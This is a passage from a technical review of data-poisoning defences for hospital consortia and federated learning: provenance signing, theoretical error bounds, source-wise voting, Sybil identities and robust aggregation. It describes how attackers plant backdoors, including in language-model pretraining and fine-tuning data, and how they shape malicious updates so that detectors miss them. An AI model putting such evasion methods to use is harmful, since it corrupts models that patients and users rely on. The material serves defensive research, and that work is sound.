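In May 2025, the NSA and other agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published guidance that gives instructions for much of this. Under this guidance, an organisation should inspect a dataset before taking it in, sign it on arrival and store it in a signed, append-only database. Whoever changes a record should sign the new version, which the organisation keeps as a separate entry. Before each training run, the software should verify the database's certificate. If verification fails, the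 organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

The agencies allow for deleting material that is no longer relevant, which seems to conflict with an append-only log. A consortium can mostly avoid the conflict by putting only hashes in the log. A hospital can then delete a patient's scan while the log still shows that a record existed.

For data from the web, the advice depends on how the publisher assembled it.

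| Kind of dataset | Advice to publishers | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|
| Curated lists of web addresses, such as LAION-2B | Attach a hash to every item, download the items again from time to time, and remove or flag any that have changed | Check the hash at download and discard whatever does not match |
| Snapshots of sites that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia | Copy pages in random order, or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
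| Raw web crawls | None, as nobody curates them | Trust an item only if it appears on many sites, and avoid crawled data without the resources to vet it |

The advice becomes weaker from the top of the table to the bottom. A hash check on a curated list is a precise instruction that software can carry out. The rule for snapshots depends on reviewers recognising malicious edits, and the agencies admit that subtle ones may get past them. The rule for raw crawls is to trust what appears on many sites, but an attacker who owns many sites, such as the operator of the Pravda network, could easily satisfy it.

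The agencies also want suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that has never looked for a backdoor can sign it honestly. The agencies say it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods for developers of large models to filter out malicious data, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They ask developers to publish evidence of how well their filters work, which would help buyers more than the certificate would.

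### What would settle the question

The most useful missing fact is how often data is poisoned before a group accepts it and how often afterwards. Hospitals and companies could report incidents to a shared register that records whether the poisoning came before or after acceptance, whether a signature check was running, and whether anyone acted on it. The register would fill slowly while so few attacks are known.

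A consortium could get answers sooner by experiment. It could set up two copies of the same training pipeline, one with signed roots and checks and one without, and invite testers to poison both. Some testers would get access to the storage, some a stolen signing key and some an ordinary member's account. The consortium would count the poisoned records that reached the model, the false alarms caused by legitimate corrections, and the staff time spent on the checks. Running the test once with a central store and once with separate hospitals would also show whether federation makes the checks stronger or just gives more people the chance to skip them.

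Tan and colleagues' planned evaluation comes closest. It would measure delays, false alarms and the work that quarantined items create. The test attacks would use malicious software packages, harmful files from model-sharing sites and models with backdoors, but not altered training records. A step of an attack would count as covered if at least one rule fired, which is easier to achieve than stopping the attack.

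The checks should catch almost every change by an intruder in the storage and almost no false labels submitted by a member. How well they work against stolen keys and careless checking is harder to predict, and the test results for those cases could change what a consortium does. If most of the poison came in through members' own accounts, a second reader for the labels would be a better use of money than faster hashing.

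## Does knowing who supplied each record limit the damage?

Provenance records show which diagnoses came from the same supplier, even if some of the diagnoses are false. If an attacker controls a minority of the suppliers, a training program that uses these records to keep each supplier's data separate can in principle learn things that no program could learn from any amount of merged data. The evidence is theorems and laboratory experiments, mostly with small models, and none of it comes from a working federation. All of it assumes that signatures or something similar make the suppliers' names reliable.

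### What an attacker can do to a merged dataset

Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that if an attacker controls a share *a* of the records, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below *a*/(1 − *a*). Adding records or computing power does not change this limit. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy therefore requires keeping the corrupted share below about 9%.

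The proof sets up two cases in which the correct labels are opposite but the data are identical. Suppose 20 hospitals merge 10,000 chest X-rays each, and an attacker controls three of the hospitals. Some scans show a faint shadow, and the model has to learn whether it indicates pneumonia or is harmless. Of the 170,000 honest scans, 30,000 show the shadow, all correctly labelled. The attacker's 30,000 scans all show it too, with the wrong label. The merged file holds 30,000 shadow scans with each label, and it would look the same if the opposite label were correct. The model can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it misreads all 30,000 honest scans with the shadow, or about 18% of the honest total. The formula gives the same figure for *a* = 0.15.

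This is a worst case, and most attacks would do less damage because few attackers will find an ambiguity of exactly the right size. But a consortium cannot safely let its share of corrupt records get close to the limit, because the amount of data it needs rises steeply there. The lower bound in *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* implies that a learner aiming for 90% accuracy needs at least 12 times as many records when 9% of them are corrupt as when 8% are.

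### Keeping the sources apart

In the X-ray example, a program that knew where each scan came from would see 17 hospitals giving one answer and three giving the other. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this information is enough to escape the limit. As long as an attacker controls fewer than half of the sources, a suitable learner keeps the excess error at or below

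2·*s*(*km*) + 6*a*·*s*(*m*)

Excess error means how much worse the trained model does than the best model of its type. The symbols are:

- *m*, the number of records from each source (10,000 in the example)
- *k*, the number of honest sources (17)
- *a*, the share of sources that the attacker controls (3 out of 20, or 0.15)
- *s*(*n*), the largest gap, for any model the learner might choose, between its error on *n* honest records and its true error

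The gap *s*(*n*) shrinks as *n* grows, because larger samples are more reliable. The term 2·*s*(*km*) is the ordinary error from learning from a limited number of honest records, and 6*a*·*s*(*m*) is the extra harm the attacker can do. Both fall towards zero as each source supplies more data, whereas the limit of Kearns and Li stays the same.

The learner works in three steps:

1. For each pair of sources, it finds the model whose error rates on the two sources differ most. That difference is the pair's discrepancy.
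2. It trusts a source if its discrepancy with at least half of the other sources is below a threshold.
3. It merges the records of the trusted sources and trains on them.

Honest sources resemble each other, so they all pass. A corrupt source passes only if it resembles at least half of the others. Most sources are honest, so that half must include at least one honest source, and the corrupt source's data can therefore shift the result only a little. In the example, a model that reads the shadow correctly gets none of those scans wrong at the 17 honest hospitals and all of them wrong at the attacker's three, so the learner excludes the three. The learner does not need to know in advance how many sources are corrupt.

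With *s*(*n*) = 1/√*n* as a simple stand-in, the ordinary term is 2/√170,000, or about 0.005, and the attacker's term is 6 × 0.15/√10,000, or 0.009. The total is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, compared with a floor of about 18 points for the merged file.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The stand-in leaves out constants, and the detailed formula from Konstantinov and colleagues gives more than 0.07 at 95% confidence, even before it adds terms for the complexity of the model. For a large neural network, those terms could be large enough to make the guarantee useless. The floor of 18 points is also the strongest version of the limit. For an attacker who holds a fixed set of sources, Konstantinov and colleagues prove a weaker floor for merged data, *a*/(8(1 − *a*)), which is about 0.022 here, and show that the error exceeds it at least one time in 20. This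 weaker floor applies to any method that merges the records before training, however robust the training is, and it does not shrink as the hospitals add data.

The learner's first step is also impractical, because nobody can search through every model that a neural network could become. Konstantinov and colleagues deliberately ignore how much computation this takes. A consortium would therefore have to approximate the comparison, and the theorem would not cover the approximation.

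### Why more sources need not help

The formula shows what kind of growth protects a consortium. The table uses the same stand-in for *s*(*n*).

| Sources | Corrupt sources | Records per source | Limit on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| 200 | 30 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 3 | 100,000 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.002 |

Ten times as many sources hardly help if the attacker's share stays at 15%. The learner judges each source by its own records, so a corrupt source with 10,000 records can distort its data just as much without being detected, however many other sources there are. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that an error of at least *a*/(8*m*) always remains in this situation, whatever the number of sources. For 10,000 records that minimum is only about 0.000002, so the true damage lies somewhere in a wide range between it and the figures in the table.

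Recruiting helps a lot if the newcomers are honest, as the last row shows. An honest hospital also gains from joining a group with a few bad members. On its own, with 10,000 scans, it would face a limit of 0.02 by the same measure, compared with 0.014 in the group. By this rough calculation, joining is worthwhile as long as the attacker controls no more than four of the 20 hospitals.

### Honest sources that differ

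The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw their records from the same population and supply equal amounts, but hospitals do neither. If 12 general hospitals and eight children's hospitals form a consortium, each children's hospital may resemble only the other seven. That is fewer than half of the remaining 19, so the learner would discard all eight, and the model would learn nothing about children.

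The consortium could raise the threshold until the children's hospitals pass, but an attacker could then submit data that deviates just as far. If honest hospitals differ by up to 10 percentage points, a corrupt one can hide a distortion of about that size, and more data will not shrink it. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mingda Qiao about sources that have different cases but agree on the correct labels. In that setting, it's possible to learn a reliable model for each source, but not one shared model for all of them. A consortium with very different members may therefore do better if each hospital keeps its own model.

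A dominant source causes a different problem. If one of the 20 hospitals supplies 60% of the scans, it is only 5% of the sources, but it will largely determine the model once its data is accepted. The consortium can give every source equal weight in training, which limits the big hospital's influence but loses much of the value of its scans. Members would have to agree to this in advance, and the big hospital is probably the one they least want to lose.

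### Harm from genuine records

An attacker can also do harm without submitting any false records. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) describes an attacker who controls some of the parties and submits only records that an honest party could have supplied. Whenever one of these parties has to provide a record, the attacker draws a genuine one and simulates the rest of the training. If the resulting model misclassifies a chosen scan, the attacker submits the record; otherwise, the attacker draws another.

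There is a proof that an attacker who controls some of the parties supplying training data can always make a chosen failure somewhat more likely. Suppose that 5% of honest training runs would produce a model that misreads a chosen scan, just by chance in which patients were included. An attacker who controlled three of 20 hospitals, picked at random, could on average raise that to about 8%. The theorem also holds when honest parties have different kinds of data.

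This is consistent with the guarantee above. The attacker only amplifies failures that chance would sometimes cause anyway, so the attack weakens as honest data makes those failures rarer. If the honest failure rate were 0.1%, the same attack would guarantee a failure rate of only about 0.3%. The attack also needs at least one simulated training run per record, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

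### Testing what happens without a source

A more practical use of provenance is to train the model with and without each source and see which version does better. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe a method of this kind for data from many devices in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They group the records by something an attacker cannot easily forge, such as the device, user account or firmware version. For each group, they train one model on all the data and another on everything except that group, then test both on a small set of trusted records. If the model trained without the group does better, they permanently delete the group.

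When each hospital's records are tested as a group, the combined effect of 100 poisoned records is easier to see than the effect of one. Grouping also takes far fewer training runs than testing records one at a time, about 20 extra runs for 20 hospitals instead of 200,000 for 200,000 scans.

Provenance is essential when nobody has trusted records to test on, because the consortium must then test on part of the same suspect data. Baracaldo and colleagues show why with a small artificial example in which a poisoned source supplied both training and test records. When they removed its training records, the model improved, but its measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the source's false test records now counted against it. When they also removed the source's test records, accuracy rose to 93%, and they could identify the source as harmful. Without provenance, they could not have known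 which test records to leave out.

The main experiments used simulated devices that were either completely honest or completely poisoned. The models were support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier. The table gives average accuracy when each device supplied 50 records. There were two classes, so 50% is no better than random guessing.

| Devices the attacker controls | No defence | Removing groups | Removing single records | Perfect detection |
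|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% | 92.6% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 50.0% | 92.7% |

The method rescues models that would otherwise be useless, but it recovers only about half of the lost accuracy. At 10% it did worse than no defence at all, probably because it sometimes deleted honest devices, and losing a whole device reduces accuracy far more than losing one record. It also needs enough trusted data. In an experiment with 1,000 training records, 200 of them poisoned, the method did not help with fewer than 120 trusted records, but its detection was almost perfect with 280.

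The largest gap in this defence is that it looks only for sources that lower overall accuracy. If a hospital planted a backdoor, the models with and without its data would score about the same, so the test would not flag the hospital. The guarantee from Konstantinov and colleagues has a similar weakness because it limits the average error. An attacker who wants the model to miss a cancer that appears in 0.5% of scans can succeed completely within an excess error of 1.4%. Baracaldo and colleagues also assume that sources act independently, and leave collusion to future work.

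### Letting the sources vote

Voting gives a guarantee about each individual answer, which is what a targeted attack threatens. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method that splits the training set into separate groups and trains one model on each. All the models then vote on how to classify a new picture. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its group, so the margin of the vote shows how much poisoning the answer can withstand.

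Suppose 50 hospitals each train a model on their own scans, and the models vote 35 to 15 for "pneumonia". Each corrupt hospital can change only one vote, which shifts the margin by at most two. If nine hospitals turned out to be corrupt, "pneumonia" would still have won an honest vote by at least 26 to 24. With ten, the honest vote could have been a tie. Nine corrupt hospitals therefore cannot change the answer, however many records each poisoned and whatever those records contain.

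Levine and Feizi do not group records by source. Their software assigns each record to a group by a number computed from its content, so their certificate counts records. Under that scheme, a hospital's 250 bad scans would reach nearly all of the 50 models. Grouping by source would limit the hospital to one vote. The proof still holds with this grouping, because it requires only that each corruption stays within one model, but they did not test this extension of their method.

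*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors planted through training data. The guarantee is only that the answer would have been the same without the poison, so the answer may still be wrong.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because every model learns from a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, into 50 groups of about 1,000. The vote was right for 70% of test pictures, and for half of the test pictures it was guaranteed to stay right if up to nine records were added or deleted. With 250 groups, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee dropped to five records, since models trained on 200 pictures rarely agree. Handwritten digits are much easier to classify. With 1,200 groups of 50 digits, the vote was 96% accurate and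 the typical guarantee covered 448 records.

So voting works well where a little data is enough to learn the task. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of *N* records can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If that is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence, provided that the models learn efficiently. Voting suits rare diseases poorly, because a hospital that sees three cases a year cannot train a model to recognise them, and its model will vote against those that can.

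Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied voting to language models that pick a software tool for a user's request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each group. The vote chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the typical request, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples to make the models call a different valid tool.

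That is close to the highest guarantee that 500 votes can give, but running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel removes the delay but needs far more hardware. The guarantee also covers only the examples added in fine-tuning. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model would give every one of them the same fault.

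Voting also did better than its guarantee in a test against a real attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the human ratings used to adjust a model and divided the ratings among only 20 groups, far too few to guarantee protection against that much poison. In the worst case for ordinary training, the attack succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% with voting.

### One attacker posing as many sources

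Every method described so far counts sources, so a Sybil attack defeats it. If 20 honest hospitals accept new members without checks, 20 fake hospitals would be enough to remove the honest majority that Konstantinov's theorem requires. In the vote of 35 to 15, 20 fake members who all vote with the minority would produce a tie.

Contribution limits have the same problem. An attacker who wants to place 250 documents, the number that worked in the 250-document study, needs five identities if each source may supply at most 50, and 25 if the limit is ten.

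How much protection comes from knowing who supplied each record depends on how hard it is to get an identity. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) observes that, where a system learns from its users, an attacker can add data just by opening an account. Opening five accounts costs almost nothing, but to supply data as five hospitals certified by a consortium, the attacker would have to break into real ones or set up fake ones that pass inspection.

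Unfortunately, strict limits on records per source are practical mainly where identities are easy to obtain. A developer can collect ten million web documents at 50 per site if 200,000 sites qualify, but the same limit would leave the 20 hospitals with 1,000 scans in total. Strict limits also make it harder to spot a corrupt source by comparison, because a small sample gives little information about its source. If the consortium's 200,000 records came from 4,000 sources with 50 records each, and the attacker again controlled 15% of the sources, the earlier formula's upper bound on excess error would rise from 0.014 to about 0.13.

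Fine-tuning data lies between these extremes. Developers often buy it from outside contractors, who sign contracts and receive payments, so a false identity takes some effort to set up. A vote like the one Ghitu and Wicker ran would also suit a few hundred contractors supplying about 100 examples each. Knowing who supplied each record would probably help most with fine-tuning data at present.

A consortium also has to decide what counts as one source. The Pravda network's many sites have a single operator, so they should count as one. Three hospitals that send their scans to the same labelling service get labels with the same mistakes, so they are one source for labels. Ten clinics with one owner may share an administrator whose password gives access to all ten. The consortium should therefore group records by whatever an attacker would have to control, which may be an owner, a supplier or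 a piece of software. Provenance records rarely include that information unless the common rules require it.

### What would settle the question for large models

Nobody has shown how these defences perform when a large language model trains from scratch. The theorems are about average error or simple classifiers, and the voting experiments cover only fine-tuning. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate the exact worst case for ordinary training without voting, but so far only for small linear models.

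Voting would require much smaller models at that scale. The largest model in the 250-document study has 13 billion parameters. If its training data were split among 50 sources, each would have 5.2 billion tokens, which is enough for a model of about 260 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The result would be 50 models, each a fiftieth of the original's size, and few developers would accept that. Contribution limits and source comparison are more realistic because they still produce a single model.

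A useful experiment would repeat the 250-document study with a source attached to every document. The original researchers scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data. The new version would divide the same 250 documents among one, five or 250 sources, and train models with a limit on documents per source, with suspicious sources removed and with no defence. It would record how often the backdoor worked, how much the model's general ability suffered and how many honest sources each defence excluded. In half of the tests, the attacker should know the rules, because an attacker who knows the limit is 50 documents per source can send exactly 50 from each.

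One of the study's smaller findings suggests a variant that would take little extra work. The attack needed more poisoned examples to succeed when the researchers packed more of them into each batch, the group of examples a model learns from in one step. They suspect that, for the attack to work, a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. If so, a developer could put each source's documents into the same few batches, so that a single malicious source could influence only a few steps. The effect appeared only when poison made up a large part of a batch, and nobody has tested grouping documents by source as a defence.

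The other missing number is the price of a false identity. A developer or consortium could hire testers to get accepted as contractors, website publishers or member hospitals, and record the time and cost. If five contractor accounts cost a few hundred dollars, a limit of 50 examples per account would add little more than that to the price of a 250-example attack.

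## Can poisoned contributions be found when no one sees all the data?

In federated learning, nobody can read every hospital's records, so nobody can compare hospitals record by record. The server receives only model updates and has to look for signs of poisoning in those. It can catch crude attacks this way, but a careful attacker can send updates that fall within the range of honest ones. Many federations also add privacy protections that stop the server from seeing individual updates. How much these limits on detection matter depends on how many participants an attacker can control, and researchers disagree about that.

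### One round of federated learning

The standard method is federated averaging. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, describe it as a cycle that repeats until the model stops improving:

1. The server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data for a few steps.
3. Each participant sends back its update, the change that its training made to every parameter.
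4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more data, and adds the result to the model.

For a parameter *u* and *n* participants, step 4 is

*u*(new) = *u*(old) + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *d*₁ is the first participant's update, and *w*₁ is its weight, the participant's number of records divided by the total. If 20 hospitals have 10,000 scans each, every weight is 0.05. But the server cannot count the scans, so a hospital that falsely claimed 100,000 would get a weight of 0.34 unless the group required a proof of size like the one George and colleagues designed.

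In an example with a single parameter and five equally weighted hospitals, four honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and an attacker at the fifth sends 11. The average is 3.0, three times the honest hospitals' average. The attacker can produce any average. Sending −14, for example, would make the average −2 and move the parameter in the wrong direction.

### Rules that resist extreme updates

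Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme updates. The table shows the results of three such rules for the five hospitals, first when the attacker submits 11 and then when a more careful attacker submits 1.1.

| Rule | What the server does | Result if the attacker sends 11 | Result if the attacker sends 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds the values and divides by five | 3.0 | 1.02 |
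| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Krum | Keeps the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 | 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) |

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates. For *n* participants and an assumed *f* attackers, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. With five hospitals, one of them an attacker, Krum uses two neighbours for each update. The total is 0.01 for an update of 1.0 and about 198 for the update of 11.

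Krum and the trimmed mean require an assumed number of attackers, and they work poorly in very small groups. With three hospitals and one attacker, Krum compares each hospital's update with 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, and the trimmed mean keeps only one hospital's value.

Some rules also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated participants. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, because it keeps one update per round and discards the rest. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's criterion, reached 86.2%.

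### Attackers who look honest, and honest hospitals that don't

When the attacker sends 1.1, it matches an honest hospital's update exactly, so no test on the numbers can tell them apart. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this tactic in its benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. Copying an honest update gives that hospital's data too much influence. More harmful attacks in the benchmark shift each parameter by a small amount, within the normal spread.

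One small shift does little damage, but the attacker can repeat it in every round. Late in training, honest updates scatter around zero. Suppose the honest hospitals send −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the attacker always sends 0.1. The average is then 0.02 instead of 0. Over 50 rounds these shifts would add up to 1.0, as far as the parameter moved in one early round, though the honest hospitals' training would partly pull it back. The attacker can do this to millions of parameters at once.

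Honest hospitals with unusual patients can also look like attackers. If the 11 had come from a children's hospital, every rule in the table would have treated it the same way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that defences with fixed thresholds discard such honest updates. Defences that always sort updates into two groups can discard them even in rounds without an attack. Their method uses a few participants known to be honest as a reference, and it outperformed earlier methods on handwritten digits, small pictures and news recommendations. A consortium could probably name two hospitals it trusts, but if both were large general hospitals, they would be a poor reference for the children's hospital.

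*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system with no central server that matches the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Small committees of participants compare each update's size and direction with the updates they already hold, and publish their figures so that anyone can recheck the vote. An unusual update leads to a temporary suspension. The system expels a participant permanently only if the published record proves misconduct, because expelling an honest hospital by mistake would also lose its data.

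The system was tested on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, against five attacks. When participants held uneven data, its precision (the share of flagged updates that really were malicious) was 49% higher than that of the best earlier system. This is a relative gain, so a consortium can't work out from it how many honest hospitals the system would suspend. The committees also see other hospitals' updates, which some hospitals would refuse to allow.

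### Why federations hide single updates

Updates can reveal private information. Kasyap and colleagues list attacks that use updates to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, or to reconstruct the record itself. Many federations therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

A common method uses masks that cancel out. Suppose the first and fifth hospitals agree on a secret random number, say 40. The first adds it to its update of 0.9 and sends 40.9, and the fifth subtracts it from its update of 11 and sends −29. The server can't work out either update from the number it receives, but the masks cancel when it adds the numbers together. In practice, every hospital shares masks with several others. The server learns only that the five updates add up to 15, an average of 3.0. It would learn the same if all five updates had been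 3.0, so it cannot calculate a median or run Krum.

Privacy and detection conflict. *CQSA* (2026) acknowledges that secure aggregation limits a server's ability to notice malicious participants. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes secure aggregation as protecting only confidentiality.

Software can calculate on hidden numbers, but robust rules are a bad fit for this because they rely on sorting and comparing. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that these operations then take a lot of computation, because the software must not reveal anything about the numbers through the way it runs. For example, it has to compare every digit of two values even if the first digit shows which is larger, since stopping early would reveal where they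 differ.

A consortium could compromise by applying secure aggregation within small groups. If 20 hospitals formed five groups of four, the server could compare the five sums. But a single attacker would make its whole group look suspicious, and three attackers in different groups would corrupt three of the five sums, enough to control the median. If the server could compare all 20 updates individually, the same three attackers would be a small minority.

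### Checking updates without revealing them

In the least demanding check, each hospital attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the size of its update is within an agreed limit, and the server adds up only the updates with valid proofs. A limit of 2 would block the update of 11, but the attacker could still send −2, which would cut the average from 1.0 to 0.4. The proofs also require extra computation from each participant, so designers keep them simple. Kasyap and colleagues object that several of these systems judge updates against the previous round's result instead of the current round's updates.

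*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for detecting intrusions in oil companies' networks, checks the direction as well as the size of each site's update. Each site splits its update into two parts and sends one to each of two servers. The servers jointly compare the update with one computed on a small trusted dataset, and learn only whether it passes. An adjustable setting admits updates that point slightly away from the reference, to avoid rejecting honest sites with unusual data, but an attacker can use the same tolerance. In all eight cases tested, the hidden check gave the same answer as the same check on visible updates, which shows that the cryptography works but not that the rule catches attackers.

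Kasyap and colleagues built a system that runs Krum, the trimmed mean and other full rules on encrypted updates. It multiplies the hidden values by a secret random number before decrypting them. This conceals their size but keeps their order, so the servers can sort them with little computation. The updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest. The system ran up to 100 times faster than an earlier one, Prio, and up to 10 times faster than another, ELSA. To use it, a hospital group would have to find two or more organisations willing to run servers and unlikely to collude.

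Trusted hardware is another option, and Lesaignoux and colleagues note that an earlier system, SEAR, already uses it. The protected processor decrypts the updates, applies the group's chosen rule and releases only the result. Combining 20 updates takes far less computing than training does, so the hardware's slowness should matter less here, though its other weaknesses remain. This is probably the most practical choice for a small consortium, because the group can use any rule it likes.

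None of these checks helps if a dishonest server can ignore the result. Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026) warn in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* that a compromised server could change the participants' weights, give them different models or collude with an attacker. Lesaignoux and colleagues make the server prove that it filtered and averaged the updates correctly, without showing outsiders which ones it rejected. Keeping the rejections secret also makes it harder for attackers to find out how far they can go before their updates are rejected. The proofs took minutes to produce and check, and the average loss of accuracy under attack was below 4%. However, the server still sees every update, a problem the researchers deliberately left aside.

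Some federations instead protect privacy by having each participant add random noise during training, a method called differential privacy. Earlier studies suggested that this also weakens backdoors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that when simulated attackers added the required noise, their backdoor became weaker, but existing defences no longer recognised their updates. When attackers skipped the noise, they planted a strong backdoor, but the defences were much better at catching them.

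Li and colleagues then designed an attack that avoids this trade-off but requires at least two cooperating participants. Its backdoor worked 90.3% of the time on average against six defences, across three image datasets and one text dataset. In their initial tests, 20% of the participants in each round were malicious. Every countermeasure they tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

### How many participants can an attacker control?

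Before 2021, papers on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy usually assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google considered this highly unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. They estimated that an attacker could poison the data on at most about 0.1% of devices. Altering the updates that phones send requires breaking into each phone, so they put that limit at about 0.01%. Both estimates come from surveys and expert discussions, not counts of real break-ins.

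Federated learning on phones is hard to attack at these rates partly because the server picks only a few devices per round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all devices are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes one. With robust aggregation rules, the simulated attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Capping the size of each update worked about as well as the more complicated rules. Limiting how many records each phone trains on also stopped most of the damage from poisoned data.

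In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) explicitly disagree that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. They simulated attackers who never communicate, which makes a large attack easier to run. In most tests, they assumed that 20% of participants were malicious. In FLTrust, one of the defences they tested, the server trains on a small trusted dataset and compares every update with its own. The server ignores updates that point the opposite way and rescales the others to the same size. Both research groups used CIFAR-10, though with different models.

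| Study and set-up | Malicious participants | Server's rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues: 1,000 participants, 25 per round | 0.1%, poisoned data | Average | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Same | 0.01%, altered updates | Average | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Mouri and colleagues: 50 participants, all in every round | 20%, altered updates | Average | 86.5% | 10.0% |
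| Same | Same | Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 29.2% |
| Same | Same | Median | 82.4% | 56.3% |
| Same | Same | Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 59.6% |
| Same | Same | FLTrust | 80.2% | 71.4% |

On handwritten digits, Mouri and colleagues found that five defences other than FLTrust failed when 5% of participants were malicious. FLTrust still worked at 30%, but it depends on the quality of its trusted dataset. When the mix of classes in that dataset was badly skewed, accuracy on a set of shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. A hospital consortium may also struggle to assemble such a dataset, since the records cannot leave the hospitals.

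These results conflict less than the researchers' conclusions do, because the two groups assumed attackers of very different sizes. They also measured damage differently. Shejwalkar and colleagues record the model's best accuracy in any round, so a model that reached 85% and then collapsed would still count as 85%. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues' figures may therefore understate the harm. However, the same researchers also ran an attack for 5,000 rounds in which 0.1% of participants altered their updates. The attack did not affect Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it reduced accuracy by less than five points under the cap on size.

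Shejwalkar and colleagues also overstate how safe plain averaging is. On shopping records, attackers who altered the updates of 0.01% of participants cut the averaged model's accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. The researchers tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy, though they acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences.

### Twenty hospitals and a billion phones

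One compromised hospital in a group of 20 is 5% of the participants, 50 times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data on phones. In a group of five it is 20%, the share used in most of the tests by Mouri and colleagues. All the hospitals usually take part in every round, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the server to select the compromised one.

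Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such groups are nevertheless safe. The members have contracts and professional IT staff, and to alter updates an attacker would have to stay inside a hospital's systems for a long time. They consider this so unlikely that they tested only poisoned data. In a simulation where a small share of an institution's customers supplied false records, this did not harm even plain averaging. Mouri and colleagues agree that an attacker is unlikely to control several institutions at once. But contracts mainly deter a hospital's management, and Abtahi and colleagues' tissue-classifier scenario needs only one compromised hospital.

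The choice of aggregation rule also determines how much influence a dominant member has. Plain averaging gives a hospital with 60% of the scans 60% of the influence, while the median treats it as one hospital among 20, so its scans have little effect. Capping its weight gives it an influence between the two.

Small groups have some advantages. Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 hospitals but about 12.5 million for 5,000 phones, so a consortium can use rules that would be too slow for a phone company. The coordinator also knows every member, so it can call a hospital whose update looks odd and ask it to inspect its scans. A phone company can't ask thousands of phone owners to check what they typed.

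### When honest mistakes look like an attack

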